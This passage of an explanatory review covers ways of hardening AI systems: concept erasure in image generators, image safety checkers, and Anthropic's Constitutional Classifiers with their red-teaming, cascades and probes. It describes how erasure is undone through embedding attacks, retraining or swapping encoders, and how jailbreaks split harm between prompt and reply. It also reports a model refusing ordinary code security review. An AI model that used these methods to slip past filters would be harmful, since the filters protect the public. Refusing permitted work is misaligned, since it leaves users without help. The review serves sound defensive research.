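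For nudity, training ran for 1,000 rounds. Each round took 30 attack steps in embedding space and then updated the weights, using five harmless prompts from a set of 243. The prompts were descriptions such as "a photo of" some everyday object, and a language model had removed any related to the erased concept.

The researchers tested the result on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open-weight generator, with an attack that optimises each prompt against the erased model. They measured attack success as the share of test prompts for which the attack restored nudity, and image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real ones. A lower FID indicates better quality.

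| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with attacks, no harmless prompts | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

When the denoiser was trained, adding harmless prompts restored most of the image quality but removed most of the robustness that the attacks had added. Training the text encoder instead gave a much better balance, but the images still matched ordinary prompts less closely than the original model's did. The CLIP score, a standard measure of this match, was 0.311 for the original model, 0.302 for ESD and 0.290 for the final version of AdvUnlearn.

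It's hard to tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from adversarial training. Plain ESD on the text encoder had even lower attack success, but it severely degraded image quality. The table doesn't include a text encoder trained with the harmless prompts but without attacks. If attacks on that encoder also succeeded about 21% of the time, the choice of component would explain the result.

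AdvUnlearn also did worse against an attack in embedding space, which succeeded on 39.44% of nudity prompts. After AdvUnlearn erased Van Gogh's style, the same attack succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 2% for the attack on ordinary text. Someone who can only type prompts into a website can't supply embeddings directly, so this weakness matters most when the weights are public.

Each training round took 78.57 seconds on one graphics processor, and the full training took almost 22 hours. Using one attack step instead of 30 cut the total to about three and a half hours but raised attack success to 28.87%.

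### Later methods

Successors to AdvUnlearn mostly change how the search chooses what to erase. STEREO (2025), as *VisualErase* (2026) describes it, alternates between searching for adversarial tokens and further erasure. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that searching with more samples finds embeddings closer to the target concept and erases it more completely, but takes more computation. Its own method guides the search with the text encoder's learned associations between words and images. *AEGIS* (2026) attributes the weakness of earlier methods to a badly chosen learning target and replaces it with an adversarial one. It still describes erasing concepts robustly without damaging other content as an unsolved problem.

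More fundamentally, training on prompts may block only the routes to a concept that start from text. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that steer the model away from a concept from those that truly remove it, and notes that erased concepts often resurface, for example when the model starts from a partly finished image. *VisualErase* cites an attack that recovers concepts without text, and concludes that robust erasure must also remove the visual routes. AdvUnlearn's best version leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the denoiser presumably retains what it learned about the erased concept.

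*TEA* (2026) contrasts training with methods that edit a few weights by formula or adjust the image during generation. These methods avoid long training but remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts, and adjusting the image during generation adds computation to every request.

### The image safety checker

Early releases of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that the developers hadn't documented. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) worked out its design from the public code. The filter passes the finished image through CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, to get a vector $e$. It compares $e$ with 17 stored vectors $u_i$, each made from a short text describing an unwanted concept, and discards the image if

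$$\frac{e \cdot u_i}{\|e\|\,\|u_i\|} > \tau_i \quad \text{for any } i.$$

Each concept has its own threshold $\tau_i$. If the image is close to one of a further set of "special care" concepts, the filter lowers the 17 thresholds and so blocks more readily. The comparison uses only the image, so the filter can't take the wording or purpose of the request into account.

Independent tests give different estimates of the checker's accuracy. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project in which people looked for prompts that produce unsafe images, the checker flagged only 40% of the images that humans had marked unsafe. It missed many of the others because it mainly targets sexual content, while the project also collected images showing violence and stereotypes.

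*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports an accuracy of 80.22% for a checker tested on 1,992 images, of which people had labelled 295 unsafe. This is worse than the 85% a checker would score by passing every image. The checker made about 394 mistakes, of which at most 295 can be misses, so it must have flagged at least 99 of the 1,697 safe images, a high false-alarm rate of 5.8% or more. The researchers had already discarded images on which the two human labellers disagreed, so the test excluded the hardest cases.

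*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) found an even lower figure, with the checker agreeing with human labels on 59.0% of 400 generated images. The Moderation API, a commercial service, agreed on 89.2%. Newer classifiers are better, but they still trade misses against false alarms. *UnsafeBench* (2024) reports that GPT-4V, a general model from OpenAI, missed 14.4% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of safe ones. Another classifier missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%.

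Studies of erasure also use such classifiers as judges, so the classifiers' errors affect the results. *ASCG* (2026) shows that NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, can label swimwear and sports clothing unsafe. It also describes the opposite error, in which the detector passes unrecognisable images that an erased model may produce when asked for nudity. The model then looks safe. Quality scores such as FID won't reveal the degraded images if researchers compute them only on harmless prompts.

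### Whether erasure survives fewer steps

Step distillation trains a student model to do in one step what the teacher does in many. The student usually starts from the teacher's weights, whereas the distillation that made unlearning more durable in language models used randomly initialised students. If a concept has been erased from the teacher, the student could in principle inherit the erasure, but it might also lose it.

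Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, compared teachers and students from two families of generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. They gave each model 1,000 explicit prompts and generated five images per prompt. The table shows the share of images that NudeNet flagged. For these results, they applied each erasure method directly to the teacher and, separately, to the finished student.

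| Erasure method | SD3.5 teacher | SD3.5 student | FLUX teacher | FLUX student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |

Distillation made both generators less safe even without erasure. Ziv and Sharif had filtered explicit pictures out of the FLUX student's training set, so exposure to them probably did not cause the change. Even without distillation, running the FLUX teacher for 16 steps instead of 50 raised its rate from 25.6% to 28.1%, and from 8.2% to 10.0% with EraseAnything.

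The students started from a higher rate, so the table somewhat exaggerates how badly erasure worked on them. ESD cut the rate by nearly as much on the FLUX student (74%) as on its teacher (78%). UCE, which edits weights by formula, cut the rate by a larger percentage on the SD3.5 student than on its teacher. EraseAnything failed most clearly, cutting the rate by 39% on the SD3.5 teacher but only 7% on the student.

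Ziv and Sharif tested directly whether erasure survives distillation by applying EraseAnything to FLUX and then distilling the erased model. The student was less safe than its erased teacher. They also trained the erasure as a small add-on to the teacher and attached it to the finished student, which came closest to the erased teacher's safety. They didn't try erasing first on SD3.5 because its kind of distillation takes too much computation.

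Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, got the opposite result on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. They counted exposed body parts that NudeNet found in images made from a public set of risky prompts:

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Detections |
|---|---|
| Original | 291 |
| Erased | 21 |
| Distilled | 290 |
| Erased, then distilled | 20 |
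| Distilled, then erased | 19 |

Here the erasure survived almost perfectly. But distillation hadn't made this generator less safe in the first place, whereas on FLUX it raised the rate by more than a quarter. The two studies also used different erasure methods, distillation methods and prompts, and Ziv and Sharif found the prompts used by Patel and colleagues much less explicit than their own. Erasure can therefore survive distillation, but a developer can't assume it will on another generator.

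Neither test used adversarially trained erasure, and neither reports attacks on a student distilled from an erased teacher. It is therefore unknown whether the robustness of a method like AdvUnlearn survives distillation. Its text encoder might work with a few-step student without further training, since Zhang and colleagues moved it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and attack success fell from 95.74% to 16.20%. On DreamShaper, a less closely related model, attack success fell only from 90.14% to 61.27%.

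### Erasing after distillation

Erasing a concept from a finished student model takes far less computation than distilling a new student. Patel and colleagues needed about 24 hours on four graphics processors to distil their model, but only 15 minutes on one to erase nudity from it. Developers can also erase concepts from a student when they have no access to its teacher.

Ziv and Sharif investigated why ordinary methods do worse on students. The weight updates for speed and safety were almost perpendicular, so they found no sign that the two goals pull the weights in opposite directions. But heavily distilled students reacted about two to five times as strongly to small changes in their weights or in the unfinished image. The direction that ESD reverses had also shifted. For SD3.5, the cosine similarity between the student's direction and the teacher's was only 0.30, where 1 means the same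 direction and 0 means an unrelated one.

They partly blame guidance, which makes this direction longer and which distillation builds into the student's weights. But when they reduced guidance during erasure, the FLUX student's unsafe rate after EraseAnything rose from 16.3% to 26.3%, which is evidence against length being the main problem. They describe their experiments as diagnostic and don't claim a full causal explanation.

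The proposed fix, Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure (DICE), keeps the ESD target but changes the training conditions. It uses the student to generate a clean image of the concept, then mixes that image with noise in evenly distributed proportions, whereas a few-step model's own schedule covers mostly noisy images. It also penalises any departure from the student's earlier predictions. Training takes about five minutes.

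DICE reduced the rate of unsafe images on the SD3.5 student from 32.3% to 3.2%, with a small loss of quality. There was still a 12.3% chance that at least one of five images was unsafe. Under two families of adversarial prompts, the rates were 12.3% and 26.5% on this student and 22.4% and 50.0% on the FLUX student. DICE did better than the other methods tested, but without adversarial training it remained easy to attack.

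Patel and colleagues solved a similar problem by changing how training compares a safe image with an unsafe one. Ordinary methods compare errors in predicting noise, which no longer reflect how a few-step student generates images. Their method, CePU, adds noise to the same image at two nearby levels, has the student predict the finished image from each noisy version, and measures how much the two predictions differ. Training makes the predictions agree for safe images and disagree for unsafe ones. On SD-Turbo, another few-step generator, detections fell from 876 to 6 across six sets of prompts, several of them written as attacks. The sets were fixed, so the result is little evidence of how CePU would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

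### Erasure and a filter together

None of these studies puts a filter behind an erased generator and measures what gets through. Ziv and Sharif ran Stable Diffusion's checker on their images, but as a second judge. On FLUX Schnell, a few-step generator whose teacher is undisclosed, the two judges gave these rates:

| FLUX Schnell | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by the safety checker |
|---|---|---|
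| No erasure | 23.5% | 56.2% |
| DICE | 4.6% | 26.9% |

If the images NudeNet flags are counted as unsafe and the checker is used as the filter, between 0% and 23.5% of images could be unsafe and still pass the filter without erasure, and between 0% and 4.6% with it. The ranges can't be narrowed using the two classifiers' separate rates, which don't show how often both flag the same image.

A proper test would count both verdicts for every image and have people, or at least a third classifier, decide what is unsafe, because a filter that also acts as the judge would score perfectly by definition. The test would need pictures from the erased model, because they may be distorted in ways the filter's developers never saw. *UnsafeBench* finds that classifiers can perform differently on real and generated images, and names the shift between the two as a key reason.

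### When the weights are public

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can check every picture before sending it. Once the weights are public, the filter is a separate program on the user's computer, and the user can run the generator without it, however accurate the filter is. The filter can still spare people from pictures they don't want to see, and a business that builds a service on the public model can enforce a filter on its own servers.

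Erasure is built into the weights, which makes it the more useful layer for a public release. But a user who has the weights can also change them. AdvUnlearn's protection is in the text encoder, which Zhang and colleagues moved easily between generators. This suggests that a user could just as easily put the original encoder back. Erasure also achieves little if users can already download an earlier version without it.

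Ziv and Sharif tested DICE against an attacker who retrains the weights to restore the concept, and the attack barely raised the unsafe rate. They suspect the attack failed for the same reasons that ordinary erasure fails on few-step students. If so, the result gives limited reassurance, because an attacker might overcome the difficulty as DICE does, by adapting the training to these students.

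## Human red-teaming and live traffic

People paid to break a filter can find attacks that automated testing misses, and live traffic is a better guide than test prompts to how often the filter will interrupt ordinary users. Anthropic has used both to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models and are probably the best-measured filters of their kind. They cover a narrow set of harms, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

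### Filters trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. The developers start with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules on permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For instance, the rules permit explaining school chemistry but forbid helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes prompts and replies for every category. The developers specify whether each text should be harmful or harmless, so they already know its label. If a new threat appears, they can revise the rules and generate new data.

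The developers also translate and paraphrase these texts, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model write new attacks. This is a form of adversarial training for the filter, although the model works from descriptions of known techniques and doesn't search for the current filter's mistakes. The permitted categories help limit over-refusal. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight input filter developed outside Anthropic, also uses a constitution to generate its training data, with rules for legitimate contexts such as journalism and victim support.

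The first version had two filters. One read the prompt, and the other scored the reply after every token, predicting whether the complete reply would be harmful. With $z_t$ for the output filter's raw score at token $t$ and $\sigma$ for the function that turns a raw score into a probability, training used the prediction

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s).$$

The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Training uses the maximum score because one high score stops a streamed reply, even if later scores are low. But the maximum sends a gradient only to the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable, so training begins with each token's own score.

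### The first red-teaming programmes

Anthropic first tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and 183 actively took part. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. Anthropic set ten questions and offered up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

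None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as those a model without safeguards would give. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. The strongest reports mostly exploited the automated grader, for example with very long answers that mentioned many of the expected terms but weren't very useful.

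The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for real use. Its resistance to attack is therefore little evidence of how a filter with an acceptable false-alarm rate would perform under attack.

Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a dangerous project has many steps, and a beginner who can't check the answers needs reliable help with all of them. They illustrate this with a simple calculation. Suppose an attacker completes a step 95% of the time after a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time after a half-detailed one. Based on the most successful participant, they assume that the guarded model gives full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of completing one step is then

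$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

With safeguards, a 20-step project has about a 0.5% chance of success, compared with 36% without them. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a bad answer by asking again, which makes the filters look more protective than they are. It also treats the best participant as typical, which makes them look less protective.

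In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

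The demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses.

### How much the model's own training contributed

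Sharma and colleagues also compared the filters with the guarded model's safety training. They took a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty programme and ran them against four versions of the system:

| System | Attack success rate (by prompt) |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Safety-trained model | about 14% |
| Safety-trained model with input filter | 2% |
| Safety-trained model with both filters | 0.5% |

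Safety training stopped about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The filters stopped about 96% of the rest and missed 0.5/14 = 3.6%, assuming that every attack that beat the whole system would also have beaten the model alone. This 3.6% is the conditional miss rate in the joint-failure formula.

A second test, using 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks selected because they worked on a model without safety training, gave similar proportions. Filters cut the attack success rate against the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, so about 5% of the attacks that beat the model also got past the filters.

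Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2025 work as showing that the system's robustness depends mainly on the robustness of its filters. The table supports this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But participants had written the prompts to get past the model and its filters together, which probably makes the safety training look weaker than it would against unselected attacks. The result also may not hold for a model with much stronger adversarial training, which would leave the filters fewer attacks to stop.

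The rate in the first row was only 16%, although a model without safety training should answer nearly everything. Sharma and colleagues think this happened because participants had changed the meaning of the forbidden questions to avoid the filters. Many of the prompts were no longer requests for the forbidden information.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse attacks that red-teamers have found. In preliminary experiments, however, fine-tuning on successful attacks didn't generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code. This was one reason the team turned to filters.

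### Refusals and cost in the first version

To make the system practical, the team trained new filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and expanded the list of permitted content. In a random sample of 5,000 live conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The increase wasn't statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, where harmless and harmful requests are most similar.

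The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Most of this came from checking prompts, which averaged about 19,300 tokens, compared with about 600 for replies. Prompts therefore made up 97% of the text the two filters read, so a cheaper way to check them would save far more than a cheaper way to check replies.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the output filter stopped replies early enough. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 replies to synthetic attacks, but in 117 of the blocked cases, a user would already have seen harmful text. A test of the final verdict alone would have counted those cases as successes.

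### Judging the reply together with the prompt

In later tests, Anthropic found attacks that split the harm between the prompt and the reply, so that each looked harmless separately. The output filter had no access to the prompt, which was needed to interpret the reply. These attacks often made the model less capable, but the size of the loss varied widely, so an attacker might find one that reduced capability only slightly.

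Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with one exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then the reply in batches of tokens as the model generates it, using the prompt as context each time. The system stores earlier computations so that the classifier doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each batch. The team didn't need a special training method because the existing type of input filter also worked well on full exchanges.

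The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair of filters, mainly because a Haiku-sized model now read the replies instead of a smaller one. In a new bounty programme with eight questions, the team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older pair, and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 and one of the two got answers to all eight questions.

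### What a cascade costs

A cascade reduces this cost by running the large classifier only on suspicious exchanges. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With $c_2 = 1$, the total is 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433, and the first stage uses 0.333/0.433 = 77% of it, as they report. The cascade uses 57% less compute than running the second stage on everything. Lowering the escalation rate further would save little, because even at zero the first stage would still use a third of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything.

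The whole system cut costs by a factor of 5.4 relative to the exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model and faster software account for a factor of 3, and the cascade accounts for the remaining 1.8. The formula predicts 2.3 for the cascade. Rounding in the reported figures could explain some of the difference, as could running costs that the formula omits.

A cascade also adds a way to miss attacks, because the second stage checks only what the first stage flags. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those it receives, 6.9% get through (1 − 0.98 × 0.95). Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their internal attack examples. The resulting false alarms use compute but don't cause refusals unless the second stage also flags them.

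Bounty participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts against this cascade, but none got the model to answer all eight questions. Outside the programme, expert red-teamers found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The abstract of the conference version presents the cascade as the production system and reports only that no attack in the red-teaming got the model to answer all eight questions in full detail. A claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore depends heavily on who did the testing.

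### An activation probe for streamed replies

Because the first stage accounted for 77% of the computation, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with an activation probe. At each token, the probe computes a raw score $z_t$ as a learned weighted sum of the guarded model's activations. For a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model, they estimate that the probe adds about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

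Like the streaming filters described earlier, the probe has to score every token, but each training exchange has only one label. An ordinary loss would push it towards a 50% probability of harm throughout any opening that harmful and harmless exchanges share. The probe's training changes this in two ways:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_s \exp(\bar z_s/\tau)}.$$

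The first formula averages the scores over the last $M=16$ tokens. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, so a single odd word doesn't stop the reply. Harmful content should produce high scores over many tokens. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number instead of 16.

The other two formulas weight the loss. The term $\ell$ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no label $y$, and the weight $w_t$ is largest on the tokens the probe scores as most likely harmful. The temperature $\tau$, set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on those tokens.

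Suppose an exchange has smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 3. The last position gets 99.5% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.06, because the two low scores on the harmless opening get little weight. With equal weights, the average loss would be 2.05, nearly all of it a penalty for scoring the opening correctly. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.03, almost entirely from the false alarm, compared with 1.05 under equal weights. The larger penalty suits streaming, where a single false alarm is enough to cut off a good reply. Since the weights always add up to 1, the probe can't achieve a low loss on a harmful exchange by giving every position a low score.

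Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with thresholds set so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe, which read every layer of the model. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the second-stage one. Removing the smoothing or the weighting made it worse, and removing both made it worse still. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

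This test has three limitations. It used a fixed set of attacks that nobody had adapted to the probe. The team counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if harmful text had already appeared. They also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, only slightly more than the length of the average live prompt in the 2025 sample.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found, using prompts about cyberattacks, that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where averaging scores over thousands of harmless tokens can hide a few harmful sentences. Using the highest score instead of the average helped. Training directly on long prompts could achieve similar results but cost over ten times as much.

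### What distillation added to the probe

The probe was also trained by distillation. A larger Constitutional Classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, gave each exchange a probability of being harmful, and the probe learned from these probabilities. Training on the yes-or-no labels that came with the synthetic data gave similar performance. The researchers used about a quarter of the available exchanges because more didn't help.

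The comparison changes the source of the labels as well as their form, so it doesn't show that soft labels are useless. The yes-or-no labels came from the instructions used to generate each text rather than from rounding the teacher's probabilities. These constitution-based labels may be more accurate than the teacher's, which could cancel out any benefit from the extra detail in the teacher's probabilities. A linear probe may also be too simple to use that detail. Still, the result suggests that a developer who already has reliable labels doesn't need a large teacher for this task.

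### Whether the probe and the classifier miss the same attacks

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the raw scores of both:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of filters ranked the red-teaming exchanges by harmfulness, to understand why combining filters helps. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than the Haiku classifier and the smaller classifier did. The probe and the Haiku classifier together also let through the fewest attacks of any pair, while adding the smaller classifier to the Haiku one helped only modestly.

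Inaccuracy is unlikely to fully explain why the probe agreed less with the other filters. A less accurate filter has noisier scores, which lowers agreement, but the probe was more accurate than the smaller classifier. It probably gets different information because it reads internal activations instead of text. The joint-failure formula requires the share of attacks that both filters miss at their thresholds, which agreement over the whole ranking doesn't measure. The team also chose the best mixing weight for each pair on the test data, which slightly overstates how well the combinations perform, although equal weights worked nearly as well.

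It's also unclear whether the probe's mistakes are independent of the guarded model's. An attack that makes Claude treat a harmful request as harmless might also change the activations that the probe reads. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. But optimised prompts got past one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes every time, and the Gemini study reports that its methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

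The Gemini study supports combining a probe with a language model. Its cascade uses the probe's score alone when that score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, always runs the second stage before it blocks. When Google's probe deferred 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. The study also reports a cascade that beat the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost, which the cost formula implies deferred at most about 2% of prompts.

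### The four systems compared

The table lists the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. It includes only high-risk vulnerabilities, and costs are relative to the older pair of filters, whose cost is set at 100.

| System | Guarded model | Relative cost | Vulnerabilities / attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
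| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. The last system passed about 5.5% of traffic to its second stage, and its probe used almost no compute, so the formula puts its compute use at 0.055. The figure for the earlier cascade was 0.433, which is 7.9 times as high. The measured values, 27.8 for the earlier cascade and 3.5 for the last system, differ by the same factor. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

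The ranking by robustness is much less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. If this system were only as robust as the older pair, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. If it were only as robust as the exchange classifier, that chance would be almost half. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but one person makes thousands of related attempts, so chance could affect the result even more.

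Dividing by the number of attempts also means the vulnerability rate can fall even if the filter is no better. This happens if participants start using software to send many small variations, which raises the number of attempts. The last programme averaged one attempt every 32 seconds, so most attempts can't have been carefully designed attacks.

Anthropic also changed the rules for the two cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking guides. Those changes should have made attacks more likely to succeed. But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from pursuing or reporting them.

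The guarded models also differ in their safety training. Cunningham and colleagues think this has little effect on the comparison between the first two systems because of the 2025 finding about the importance of filters, but that finding came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 refuses more attacks than Claude Sonnet 3.7, some of the improvement in the table comes from the model rather than the filters. Testing all four filters with the same model would separate the filters' effect from the model's.

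The last system flagged 0.05% of all traffic over a month in a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the existing service. That is about 32% less than the 0.073% of live traffic refused by Anthropic's later version of the older pair. Anthropic describes the drop as 87% because it measures from an earlier figure of 0.38%. That figure was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, estimated from 19 conversations, so it isn't directly comparable with a share of all traffic. The last system would refuse more exchanges than either the exchange classifier or the first cascade, including about 1,400 more in every ten million than the first cascade.

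Results on weapons questions may not carry over to other harms. Everyday users seldom need detailed help with nerve agents, so a strict filter on that topic inconveniences few of them. Anthropic's safeguards have been less effective against prompt injection, where the attacker's text may look like ordinary instructions. Its report on Claude Opus 4, quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, gives attack success rates of 29% without safeguards and 11% with them on around 600 scenarios. This shows that an outside layer doesn't always reduce attacks by 95%, although these safeguards were different from the weapons filters.

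### Tests by outsiders

Bounty participants come from outside Anthropic, but the company chooses the questions, the rewards and the definition of success. Government testers have more freedom. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes how his team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attacks on Constitutional Classifiers, reported them and worked with Anthropic on fixes. AISI's December 2025 trends report covers several developers. According to UKTN (2025), every system AISI tested could be bypassed in some way, but the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold. Computer Weekly reports that it rose from minutes to several hours.

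On 17 February 2026, AISI announced a fully automated attack that worked against both Constitutional Classifiers and an OpenAI input classifier. AISI believes it is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The announcement describes Anthropic's defence by citing results from the 2025 public demonstration, so the attack may not work against the version with the probe. People had needed about 3,700 hours to find one fully successful attack in that demonstration, but this figure is now weaker evidence of the defence's strength because software can repeat a working method with little effort.

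In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a research organisation that had earlier red-teamed some versions of Anthropic's filters. They assembled 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and chose 500 more with guidance from experts. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

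| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had none. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker using random search would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests cover whole products, so they can't show whether Claude's result comes from its filters, its training or something else. They do show that a commercial product can be strongly protected against widely available attacks, and that some competitors aren't.

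Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations of techniques is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain. Timm and colleagues also excluded every attack that adapts to the target's responses, including AISI's. They write that meeting their standard doesn't guarantee a secure model.

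A count of universal jailbreaks also leaves out narrow ones, which can have serious consequences. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off all customers to comply. According to Willison, the company understood that the order was prompted by a possible jailbreak for finding software flaws. Anthropic called the technique narrow and non-universal, and said it had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

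Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, said Fable 5 had refused to review code for security problems but had agreed to fix the same code. She considered this normal defensive work and argued that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

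## Building and running the layers as one system

A filter has to suit the model it guards, so the order in which a developer builds the layers matters. For a chatbot that has to be small, a sensible order is:

1. Adversarially train the large model.
2. Distil it into a smaller one.
3. Attack the smaller model and repair any safety it has lost.
4. Fit the filters to the smaller model's replies.
5. Set the filters' thresholds on ordinary traffic.
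6. Attack the complete system.

No known experiment has compared this order with others for all three layers, so the case for it rests on what each step requires from the earlier ones.

### The reason for each step

Adversarial training comes first because it changes the weights, and the filters depend on what those weights produce. A robust large model can also serve as the teacher for several smaller ones. A developer who plans to release only one small model could reasonably distil first and adversarially train the student afterwards, which avoids training for robustness that distillation may then remove. Still, in tests by Goldblum and colleagues, an adversarially trained image classifier did slightly better when it also learned from a robust teacher. For image generators, erasing a concept after distillation may be better, because it takes minutes and a developer can repeat it.

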